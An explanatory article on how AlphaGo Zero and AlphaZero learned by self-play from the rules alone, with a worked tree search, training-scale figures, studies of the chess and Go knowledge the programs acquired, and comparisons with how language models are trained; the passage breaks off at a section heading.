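# Self-Play from Known Rules: How AlphaZero Exceeded Human Data and What Carries Over to Language Models

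## What is self-play from known rules, and how does AlphaZero learn by it?

In self-play, a program learns by playing against copies of itself. The best-known programs trained this way are AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which DeepMind, a London company that is part of Google, presented in 2017. AlphaGo Zero plays Go, an East Asian board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and compete for territory. AlphaZero plays Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Their designers gave them the rules but no human games. Both programs began by playing random moves, and within days they played better than the strongest people.

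*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that after three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Lee was the program that had defeated Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016, and the two programs played under the time controls of that match. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo Lee over several months, partly on records of human games. AlphaGo Lee ran on 48 tensor processing units (TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks), while AlphaGo Zero ran on four.

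AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any of the knowledge people have collected over thousands of years. It started with the rules, which fit on a page, and had learned a great deal about good play by the time it beat an earlier version of AlphaGo 100 games to 0. That knowledge can only have come from the rules, the results of its practice games, and the computation DeepMind used to look ahead. Separating these contributions requires a close look at how the program learns.

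### Games, results and ratings

Here, "rules" means a program that determines which moves are legal in a position, what position follows each move, and when the game is over. A game of Go ends when both players pass; for AlphaGo Zero, the designers added a limit of 722 moves, twice the number of points on the board. The program then assigns the finished game a win signal of +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. This signal is sparse. A player who captures twenty stones in the middle of the game receives nothing for them, and the result at the end is the only signal for evaluating all the moves that came before.

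Go, chess and shogi are zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. They are also games of perfect information, meaning that every player knows all the relevant facts (Plaat, *Learning to Play*, 2026). Both properties help self-play. Because both players see the whole position, and a good result for Black is an equally bad one for White, a single network can judge the game for both sides by changing the sign of its score. Self-play can also work without perfect information. In Stratego, players hide the identity of their pieces from each other, yet in 2026 a program named Ataraxos beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer by 15 games to one, with four draws, after playing 163 million games against itself. Its main advantage was a second neural network that estimates what the hidden pieces are, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego*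 (2026).

A program that has a game's exact rules can search, which means trying out moves on an internal copy of the board before committing to one. If it could follow every possible game to its end, search would find the best move with certainty. Researchers used search to solve checkers in 2007, showing that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Go has far too many possible games for this. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, estimates that a game lasts around 150 moves with around 250 choices at each, which gives a tree of roughly 10³⁶⁰ positions, compared with an estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

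A Go program can therefore examine only a small part of the tree, and it needs a policy and a value to choose that part well. A policy gives each move a probability based on how promising it looks. A value is an estimate of who will win, based only on the position. In DeepMind's programs, both come from neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. In supervised learning, a network learns its weights by imitating examples that include the right answer, such as positions paired with experts' moves. In reinforcement learning, the program learns without such examples by acting, receiving rewards, and changing its weights to make rewarded behavior more likely.

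Researchers compare players on the Elo scale, where the gap between two ratings predicts the score between them. A gap of 200 points means the stronger player should win about 75% of the games. Only the gaps have meaning, and ratings can become inflated when a group of programs play only each other. So Silver and colleagues included the games against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol when they computed the ratings of the AlphaGo programs, because the ratings were unrealistically high without them.

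### From AlphaGo Fan to AlphaZero

Self-play is much older than DeepMind, and Plaat recounts two early examples. Arthur Samuel began writing a checkers program in 1949, and later versions of it learned partly from games against themselves. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon started from random weights and reached world-class strength in 1992 with the help of some handcrafted knowledge and a simple search.

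AlphaGo Fan, the first program in DeepMind's line, relied heavily on human games. Its policy network first learned to predict about 30 million moves that strong players had made on an online Go server. Dean notes that this network alone won 11% of its games against Pachi, an open-source Go program. The network then played over a million games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, with updates that made the moves it had played more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. Its win rate against Pachi rose to 85%. The improved policy played another 30 million games against itself, and a separate value network learned to predict the winner of each from a single position. In matches, AlphaGo Fan chose its moves with a search that combined these networks with rollouts, quick simulated games played to the end by a smaller, faster policy.

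AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. Five months later, AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol 4–1. It had larger networks, and its value network learned from games that the full program had played using search. DeepMind repeated this procedure several times, each round building on the last. Silver and colleagues regard the procedure as a first step toward learning without human games.

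AlphaGo Master followed around the start of 2017 and won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. In May 2017, AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0. Master already had the network design, search and learning algorithm of AlphaGo Zero, but it kept the handcrafted input features, rollouts and initial training on human games that AlphaGo Zero dropped.

| Program | Date | Human games in training | Hardware in play | Elo |
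|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | yes | 176 graphics processors | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | yes, at the start | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | 2017 | no | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

The ratings come from a tournament with five seconds per move. The version of AlphaGo Zero in the last row was larger and trained longer than the one that won 100–0. Its 327-point lead over Master predicts about 87 wins in 100 games. In a separate match with two hours of thinking time per side, it beat Master 89–11.

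In December 2017, Silver, Hubert and colleagues extended the method to chess and shogi in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* and named the result AlphaZero. A fuller evaluation appeared in *Science* a year later. MuZero, a successor from 2020, learned to plan without being given the rules.

### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero consists of a neural network and a search procedure, and each improves the other during training. The network takes a position *s* and returns a pair (*p*, *v*). The policy *p* gives a probability for each of 362 moves (the 361 points of the board and the pass). The value *v* is an estimate between −1 and +1 of how the game will end for the player about to move. The network's input is a stack of grids marking where each side's stones stood in the last eight positions, plus one grid showing whose turn it is. Training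 begins with random weights, so both outputs are meaningless at first.

The program then plays games against itself. At every turn it runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which explores continuations from the current position in 1,600 simulations and takes about 0.4 seconds. The name comes from older programs, which finished each simulation with random moves, whereas AlphaGo Zero stops early and uses the network's value. The search counts how often it tries each move and converts the counts into a list of probabilities, π. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program picks its move at random in proportion to the counts, so that the games vary. After that it plays the move with the highest count. It also mixes random noise, with a weight of one quarter, into the network's probabilities for the current position, so that the search may try any legal move, even one to which the network gives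 a low probability.

When the game ends, the program scores the final position by the rules. For every turn, it stores the position *s*, the search probabilities π, and the result *z*, which is +1 if the player to move won the game and −1 if that player lost. A game of 200 moves therefore yields 200 examples, all with the same result except for its sign. To save computation, the program resigns games that look lost. It plays a tenth of its games to the end regardless, to estimate how many of the resigned games it would have won, and adjusts the resignation threshold to keep that share below 5%.

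While new games come in, the network trains on positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games. The aim is to bring *p* closer to π and *v* closer to *z*. A single number, the loss *l*, measures how far off the network is:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value. If the network gives *v* = 0.1, the term equals 0.9², or 0.81, when the player wins and 1.1², or 1.21, when the player loses. The second term compares the two lists of probabilities. It multiplies the search's probability for each move by the logarithm of the network's probability, adds up the products and reverses the sign. The total is smallest when the lists agree. In the third term, θ stands for all the network's weights, ‖θ‖² for the sum of their squares, and *c* for a small constant, 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero. This term penalizes large weights to discourage overfitting, which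 is when a network memorizes its examples instead of learning what they have in common. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers *l*.

After every 1,000 of these updates, the new network plays 400 games against the best network so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over generating the games, in batches of 25,000.

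Self-play can improve the network because the search usually picks better moves than the network does alone; in the finished program, the search adds about 2,000 Elo points. Training on π teaches the network to predict, without searching, what took 1,600 simulations to work out, and the next search starts from those better predictions. Apart from the simulations that happen to reach the end of a game, the results *z* are the only source of information about who is winning that doesn't come from the network's own estimates.

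This design does not guarantee steady progress. Earlier research gave reason to expect that a program learning by self-play would oscillate in strength or lose skills it had already learned, but Silver and colleagues observed neither problem. By the end of the first day, the program was beating a network of the same design that had learned from human games, and after 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee.

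Plaat attributes the stability to the very large number of games, the constant exploration and the small size of each update, though he adds that people who tried to reproduce the program spent much of their time on tuning. He attributes the speed to self-play acting as a curriculum, since a player whose opponent is always a copy of itself meets problems in order of difficulty. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero's games were largely greedy attempts to capture stones, much like those of human beginners, so it had to learn to beat an opponent at that level. The explanation is plausible, but Plaat bases it on general studies of curricula in machine learning, not on an experiment that removed the curriculum from AlphaGo Zero.

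AlphaZero keeps the training loop but drops some features specific to Go. Chess and shogi games can end in draws, so *z* may also be 0, and *v* estimates the expected result. A Go position is equivalent after a rotation or reflection, which let AlphaGo Zero turn each training position into eight. Chess lacks these symmetries because pawns move only forward, and AlphaZero doesn't use them in any of its three games. It also drops the 400-game qualifying match. Instead, it continually updates a single network, which always plays the next games. The settings are the same for all three games, except for the amount of exploration noise and the schedule for the size of the updates.

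### One search, worked by hand

The search builds a tree. Its root is the current position, and its branches are moves. For each move *a* in a position *s* the program keeps the number of visits N(*s*, *a*), the average value Q(*s*, *a*) of the simulations that went through the move, and the prior P(*s*, *a*), which is the probability that the network gave to the move. A simulation starts at the root and repeatedly takes the move with the highest score:

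Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √ΣN(s, b) / (1 + N(s, a))

The sum Σ runs over all legal moves *b* in the position, so the number under the square root is the total number of visits so far. The constant *c* sets how much the search explores and is different from the *c* in the loss. Q is higher for moves that have turned out well. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves to which the network assigns high probability and that the search has seldom tried. This bonus shrinks with every visit to the move itself and grows slowly with visits to the others.

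The simulation stops at the first position not yet in the tree, and the network evaluates that position once. The network's policy gives the prior probabilities of the moves available there. The search includes the network's value in the average for every move on the path, reversing the sign at each change of player. If the game is over at that position, the search uses the result under the rules instead of the network's value.

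Suppose a player has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. B is a good move, but A runs into a strong reply. Let *c* be 1, let untried moves have Q = 0, and let all values be from the viewpoint of the player choosing the move. Before the first simulation there are no visits, so the square root is zero and all three moves score 0. We break the tie here by choosing the move with the highest prior, which is A.

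| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | +0.1 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | −0.7 |
| 3 | −0.02 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B | +0.4 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.17 | B | +0.5 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.20 | B | +0.3 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.22 | B | +0.4 |
| 7 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.24 | B | +0.4 |
| 8 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.26 | B | +0.4 |

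The first simulation gives A a slightly favorable value of +0.1. A's score for the second simulation is 0.1 + 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.40, still the highest, so the search returns to A. It now goes one move deeper and reaches the opponent's strong reply, which the network values at −0.7. A's average drops to −0.3. With two visits in total, the square root is 1.41, so A's score becomes −0.3 + 0.6 × 1.41/3, or −0.02, while B's is 0.3 × 1.41 = 0.42. The search switches to B, gets a favorable value, and keeps choosing B.

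After eight simulations, A has two visits, B has six and C has none, so π is 0.25, 0.75 and 0. If the search continued and B's average stayed at 0.4, it would return to A at the seventeenth simulation, when the growing bonus would raise A's score to 0.50, against 0.48 for B. A move with a poor early evaluation is therefore searched less for a while, but it isn't excluded.

These probabilities become a training target. With the old priors, the second term of the loss is 1.03. It would fall to 0.56, the lowest possible for this π, if the network returned 0.25, 0.75 and 0. Gradient descent moves the network partway there, so in similar positions the search will try B sooner and explore it more deeply. However, this correction depends on the accuracy of the eight values in the last column, which all came from the network. If the network had overvalued B, training on these probabilities would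 still have pushed it toward playing B, and the mistake would have lasted until the results of finished games lowered the value.

### The scale of the runs

The program that won 100–0 played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. Its network had 20 residual blocks, which are groups of layers, and went through 700,000 updates on 2,048 positions each. If these games lasted about 150 moves, Dean's figure for a typical game of Go, they contained over 700 million positions, about 25 times the number of human moves that AlphaGo Fan had learned from. The searches used to choose the moves would have used more than a trillion simulations. The second run used a network with 40 blocks and took about 40 days, 29 million games and 3.1 million updates.

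| Run | Training time | Games of self-play | Simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks | 3 days | 4.9 million | 1,600 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks | 40 days | 29 million | 1,600 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 800 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | 800 |
| AlphaZero, Go (2017 run) | 34 hours | 21 million | 800 |

AlphaZero's training times were short because DeepMind used so much hardware. It generated the games on 5,000 TPUs, so nine hours of chess training used 45,000 chip-hours, or more than five years of work for one chip. AlphaZero played its 44 million games at roughly 1,360 a second.

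In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues matched AlphaZero against the strongest programs for each game in the final evaluation. Its chess opponent was Stockfish, the 2016 computer world champion, which used a position evaluation that human experts had refined by hand. AlphaZero's rating passed Stockfish's after four hours of training. Once fully trained, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. In shogi, it won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion.

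After a new 13-day training run, AlphaZero won 61% of its Go games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. Silver and colleagues take this as evidence that the general method can make up for not using Go's symmetries. It can, but AlphaZero also trained for longer and on twice as many positions per update, so the match does not show that giving up the symmetries did no harm. Independent training runs ended at similar strength, so the results are unlikely to be due to a lucky run. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) suggest in the company's announcement, *AlphaZero*, that the method could potentially master any game of perfect information.

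### How a language model learns

Developers train a language model in a different order. Like AlphaZero, it is a neural network, and its output resembles AlphaZero's policy in that it gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. In the first stage, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. The weights start out random, as AlphaZero's do, but the targets are human choices. Reinforcement learning comes afterward. The model answers questions or works through tasks, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes the kind of text that earned high rewards more likely. Sometimes the reward comes from an exact checker, a program that decides by fixed rules whether an answer is right, for instance by running code or verifying a proof. This is called reinforcement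 learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Where no exact checker exists, developers use a learned judge, a model trained or prompted to score answers. DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that the latest versions of Gemini, Google's family of language models, use some of the techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero. But the order of a language model's training is closer to that of AlphaGo Fan, which first imitated people and then improved by trial and error, than to that of AlphaGo Zero.

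## In what sense did AlphaZero exceed human data?

Saying that AlphaZero exceeded human data can mean that it beats human players, that it knows things about the games that no human record contains, or that it became strong without using such records. Each of these claims can be true without the others. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 using chess knowledge that people had programmed into it, so only the first claim holds for it. A program could also learn without human records and end up knowing only what people already knew.

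### Playing strength

The evidence that AlphaGo Zero beats people is indirect, because Silver and colleagues report matches only against other programs. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master, which had both beaten top professionals. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) reports that no human Go player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero's rating is 5,185. The gap isn't exact, because the two ratings come from different groups of players, but it is large enough to leave little doubt that AlphaGo Zero would win an ordinary game. In chess, AlphaZero outplayed Stockfish, at a time when computers had already been stronger than people for many years.

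This strength comes from the network and the search together. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network is rated slightly below AlphaGo Fan. Researchers also later found exploitable weaknesses in superhuman Go programs, so strength in ordinary games doesn't rule them out.

### Learning without human games

To compare self-play with learning from people, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture to predict the moves and winners of amateur games from KGS, an online Go server. After three days, it predicted 60.4% of the moves in KGS games it had not seen, more than any previously published network. On a collection of professional games, the human-trained network predicted 54.3% of the moves and the self-taught one 49.0%. Even so, when both played with search, the self-taught network was beating the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training.

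Predicting people's moves is a different task from playing well. When a professional makes a mistake, a network that repeats it scores higher on prediction than one that chooses a better move. Even so, the gap in prediction accuracy is small. A network trained without any human games chose the professional's move about half the time, and the larger version trained for 40 days did so slightly more often, at 51.3%.

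The paper is inconsistent about which network better predicted the results of professional games. The text says the human-trained network did, but the table of errors lists a higher mean squared error for that network (0.207) than for the self-taught one (0.177). If the table is right, the self-taught network was better at predicting results even in games between people.

The two networks in the experiment differed in more than the source of their games. The human-trained network learned to imitate a fixed collection of amateur games, while the self-taught network's games improved as it did. The human-trained network also had only one move to imitate in each position, whereas the self-taught network learned from the probabilities the search assigned to all the moves. So the result shows that self-play beats imitating amateurs, but it doesn't show whether human games would be a useful starting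 point for self-play.

AlphaGo Master, which began with human games and then trained with AlphaGo Zero's algorithm, comes closer to answering that. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11, which shows that human games were unnecessary. The result doesn't show that they held Master back, because Master also used handcrafted input features and rollouts, either of which could have weakened it. Silver and colleagues also do not say how long Master trained, whereas AlphaGo Zero had trained for 40 days. A clean test would compare two otherwise identical programs, one starting from random weights and the other from a network trained to imitate people. Master's 60 wins against professionals do show that starting from human games did not limit it to human strength.

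AlphaGo Zero had some human help besides the rules. Its designers matched the network's structure to the grid of the board, made use of the board's symmetries, and tuned the search settings with a network from a preliminary run. But they gave it no advice about play, not even the rule in all earlier Go programs against filling in one's own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. AlphaGo Zero had to learn that filling in eyes is usually a bad idea.

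### What the programs rediscovered

Much of what AlphaGo Zero learned was already known to human players. Silver and colleagues found five common joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals play, in its games during the three-day run, and recorded when each first appeared. After 10 hours, the program favored a weak corner move. After 47 hours, its most frequent corner sequence was the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters the corner at the point three lines from each edge. Professionals often play this too, but AlphaGo Zero later switched to a variation that people had not known.

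AlphaGo Zero's games after 19 hours of training showed a grasp of territory and of life and death (whether a group of stones can avoid capture). But it did not learn everything in the order that people do. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, threatening to capture it at every turn. Ladders are among the first things beginners learn, yet AlphaGo Zero understood them only late in training. Silver and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it. One possible reason is that a ladder can cross the whole board. Each layer of the network combines information from neighboring points, so the network needs many layers to connect the two ends, while a person can follow the diagonal by eye.

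In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts inside the network. They fed it positions from human games and recorded its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. For each concept, such as king safety, they fitted a probe, a weighted sum of activations, to predict the concept's value. If a probe works on new positions, and works better than one given only the raw board, the network has computed something closely related to the concept. The researchers took many of the concepts from Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation function and added 116 of their own.

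Many of the probes worked well. After 64,000 of the million training steps, a probe could account for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. McGrath and colleagues also tested which concepts best predicted AlphaZero's own value estimates as training went on. Material, the pieces each side has left, began to matter around 16,000 steps, as it does early on for human beginners. King safety, threats and mobility followed from 32,000 steps, and by 128,000 steps the value AlphaZero placed on each type of piece was close to the usual textbook figure. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, reached a similar view before he saw these results, by studying games between successive versions of AlphaZero. He concluded that the 32,000-step version beat the 16,000-step version because it valued material better, and that the 64,000-step version was better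 at king safety.

The history of AlphaZero's openings looks less human. Nearly all recorded games from before 1800 begin with the same move, 1.e4, and players widened their choice over the following centuries. By the end of the twentieth century, first moves in top-level play were about as varied as an even choice among four. AlphaZero instead narrowed its choice, from 20 equally likely first moves to the equivalent of seven or eight, and some of that remaining variety comes from randomness its designers added to the training games. It also adopted some ideas sooner than people had. Players long regarded the Berlin defense, a reply to the Ruy Lopez opening, as slightly inferior, until Kramnik adopted it at the top level. Two of four training runs came to prefer the Berlin, while the other two preferred the more traditional reply. In the run that McGrath and colleagues followed in detail,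 AlphaZero came to prefer the Berlin soon after it had mastered the basics.

A successful probe shows only a correlation. The network may have computed something that usually accompanies the concept, and it may not use the concept to choose its moves. Some probes failed, particularly for concepts involving pawns. Probes also cannot show whether AlphaZero discovered new concepts, because they can find only those people have already defined.

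### Ideas that people did not have

The best-known candidate for knowledge beyond the human record is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play it, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, so the move is also evidence that a program can start from human play and go beyond it.

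Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched systematically for such knowledge. They first compared the network's activations on positions from grandmasters' games with its activations on positions from AlphaZero's own games. In one late layer, the activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. The raw positions varied in nearly the same number of directions (728 for AlphaZero and 730 for humans), so a wider range of positions in AlphaZero's games does not explain the difference.

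They then looked for individual concepts, each represented by a list of numbers *v*. For a given position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and compared it with worse lines that the search had rejected. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activations *t* moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activations at the same point in a rejected one. The method finds the *v* with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfies

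v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

*v* describes something that is more present throughout the chosen plan than in the alternatives, and it uses as few of the activations as possible. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

This produced many candidates, and Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. To check that a concept was useful, they took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. To check that a concept was new, they tried to reconstruct *v* from patterns in the activations for human games and from patterns in those for AlphaZero's games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

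Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
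| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to solving 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square near the center. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn in front of the king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Four moves after its first bishop move, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which are normally worth much less. White is better after this sacrifice only because the Black pawn has advanced, and would otherwise be lost. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, but the combination goes against the principles people use to choose moves, and the grandmasters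 described some of AlphaZero's ideas as "something new" and "not natural".

The experiment is a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. It had only four participants, and the puzzles they solved before and after seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have differed in difficulty. Seeing the solutions may also have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions could have tested this. The researchers made that comparison when teaching the early version of AlphaZero, but not when teaching people.

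Go offers evidence on a larger scale. Professionals would have had little to learn from these programs if the human record had already contained the best moves. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. After AlphaGo appeared, the quality of the moves rose and previously unseen moves became more common. Shin and colleagues argue that the players did more than copy the programs. Their measure of quality comes from KataGo, an open-source program that also learned by self-play, so a higher score partly reflects similarity to what such a program would play. Their data also can't establish that the programs caused the change.

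*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment that provides stronger evidence of a causal link. Korean Go players serving in the army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The paper also reports that the quality of decisions in Go had been fairly stable until a free program of this kind came out in early 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, with the largest gains among younger players.

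People seem to have understood much about Go before self-taught programs appeared, at least in the opening. Beheim analyzed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024 and found that the mix of opening moves changed sharply in 2018, but the pace of change soon fell back to its earlier level and no new family of openings appeared. Beheim concludes that people and self-taught programs had largely converged on the same openings. This convergence began long before the programs existed. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero more and more often over the last 300 years, with a steep rise after 2017, when people could study such programs. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts a harsher judgment from Ke Jie, who said after losing to AlphaGo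 that computers had shown humans to be "completely wrong" about the game. Beheim's main measure covers only the first two moves of a game, so it can miss improvements in later play. The findings fit together if people's broad plans were mostly sound and the programs' new knowledge lay in details and in judgments about particular positions.

### Exceeding the data by averaging it

A model can also outplay everyone it learned from without any self-play. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models much as developers pretrain language models. Each model learned to predict the next character in the written moves of games from the website Lichess, without ever receiving the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers limited each model to games by players below a certain rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating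 of around 1,500, while the one trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players.

Suppose a model imitates *k* players perfectly, and let fᵢ(y | x) be the probability that player *i* chooses move *y* in position *x*. The model then learns their average:

f(y | x) = (1/k) · Σ fᵢ(y | x)

If the model chooses moves at random with these probabilities, its expected score is also the average of the players' scores, so it can't beat the best of them. The gain comes from lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favors its most probable moves. At a temperature of 1, the model follows the learned probabilities, while near 0 it almost always plays the most probable move, which amounts to holding a vote among the players.

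For example, suppose ten players each find the best move in a position half the time and otherwise blunder, each in a different way. Averaged across the players, the best move has a probability of 50% and each blunder 5%. At low temperature, the model plays the best move every time, although every player misses it half the time. Now suppose that six of the ten share a misconception and always play the same bad move, while the other four always play the best one. At low temperature, the model plays the bad move every time, which makes it worse than those four players.

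The vote can also combine different kinds of expertise. Zhang and colleagues prove that if each player is an expert in some positions and guesses in the rest, the model can play better overall than any of them. But in each position where the model plays well, at least one of those players was an expert.

The gain runs out because weak players make many different mistakes, which cancel out in the vote, whereas stronger players' mistakes may be more alike. Zhang and colleagues found that, in positions that occurred often enough to compare, players' choices varied less in the data with the 1,500 limit than with lower limits. They suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1,500-rated player does not resemble a 2,000-rated one in this way. They also state that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach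 of human experts.

Averaging is one of several ways to improve on a set of sources. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes removing errors from selecting the right expert and from generalizing beyond what the experts know. In its experiments with simulated experts, diverse training data helped. But even a model that generalizes well has to work from what its sources wrote. AlphaZero's training data have no such fixed limit, because the games it learns from improve as its play improves.

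## How can so few rules yield so much knowledge?

AlphaZero could keep improving without new human examples because the rules of a game, together with the win signal, determine which moves are best in every position. Given enough time, a Go player could work out these moves from the rules alone. In a very small game, anyone can do this for every position.

### A game small enough to solve

Seven stones lie in a pile. Two players take turns removing one or two stones, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Should the first player take one or two?

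Backward induction finds the answer by starting from the end. If no stones are left, the player to move has lost, because the opponent has just taken the last one. With one or two stones left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With three left, either move leaves the opponent with one or two, so the player to move loses. Every later row of the table follows from the rows above it. A position is a win if at least one move leaves the opponent in a losing position, and a loss otherwise.

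| Stones left | Stones left after a move | Player to move | Winning move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | loses | – |
| 1 | 0 | wins | take 1 |
| 2 | 1 or 0 | wins | take 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 1 | loses | none |
| 4 | 3 or 2 | wins | take 1 |
| 5 | 4 or 3 | wins | take 2 |
| 6 | 5 or 4 | loses | none |
| 7 | 6 or 5 | wins | take 1 |

The first player should take one stone. The same procedure works for any finite two-player zero-sum game with perfect information and no element of chance. Let v(s) be +1, 0 or −1 if the player to move in position *s* can force a win, can force only a draw, or must lose against best play. If *s′* is the position after a move, then

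v(s) = the largest value of −v(s′) over all legal moves.

The minus sign is there because it is the opponent's turn at *s′*. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (Garrido Merchán, 2026) traces this reasoning to Ernst Zermelo, who proved in 1913 that in every such game either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw. Each position in Go therefore has a correct value, whether or not anyone has computed it.

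The finished table for the stone game reduces to one pattern: the player to move loses when the number of stones is a multiple of three. Whether that player takes one stone or two, the opponent can take enough to bring the total removed to three, which leaves another multiple of three. With this pattern, we can find the right move for a million stones without the table. A million divided by three leaves a remainder of one, so the player to move should take one stone. The pattern isn't stated in the rules, and a person who knows the rules well may play many games before noticing it.

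Other games are harder to compress. Garrido Merchán had a language model write the weights of neural networks for ten games, using only the rules and no training, and recorded how many positions each exact network stored individually. The network for Nim, a game with several piles of stones, stored none, because a formula covers every position. The one for tic-tac-toe stored about 18 in every thousand. For two chess endgames, the only exact networks stored every position. But a long list doesn't prove that no shorter description exists. The network for Wythoff's game, a relative of Nim, stored 890 positions in every thousand, although mathematicians have long known a short formula for that game.

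### Why nobody can fill in the table for Go

Each of the 361 points on a Go board is empty, black or white, which gives 3³⁶¹, or about 1.74 × 10¹⁷², arrangements, according to MathWorld. Most are illegal because they contain stones that should have been captured. Tromp's *The Number of Legal Go Positions* gives the exact number of legal positions, which is about 2.08 × 10¹⁷⁰, or 1.2% of the total. The tree of possible games is far larger, at 10³⁶⁰ by Dean's estimate, because different orders of moves can lead to the same position.

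The number of Go positions is still far too large for backward induction. If each of the 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe had evaluated a billion billion positions a second since the Big Bang, they would have covered about 10¹¹⁵ by now. A complete table would need even more entries than there are positions, because Go restricts repeating earlier positions, so the legal moves can depend on the previous moves.

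AlphaGo Zero's longest training run of 29 million games included only a few billion positions. Once a new game leaves the familiar openings, almost every position is new to the program. To play well in these positions, its network must have found regularities that do for Go, imperfectly, what multiples of three do for the stone game.

Tromp's count of legal Go positions shows how much computing a regularity can save. In *Combinatorics of Go*, Tromp and Farnebäck (2016) obtained the exact number without listing the positions. They used dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by combining the solutions of smaller ones, and this made the computation feasible.

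### The puzzle in bits

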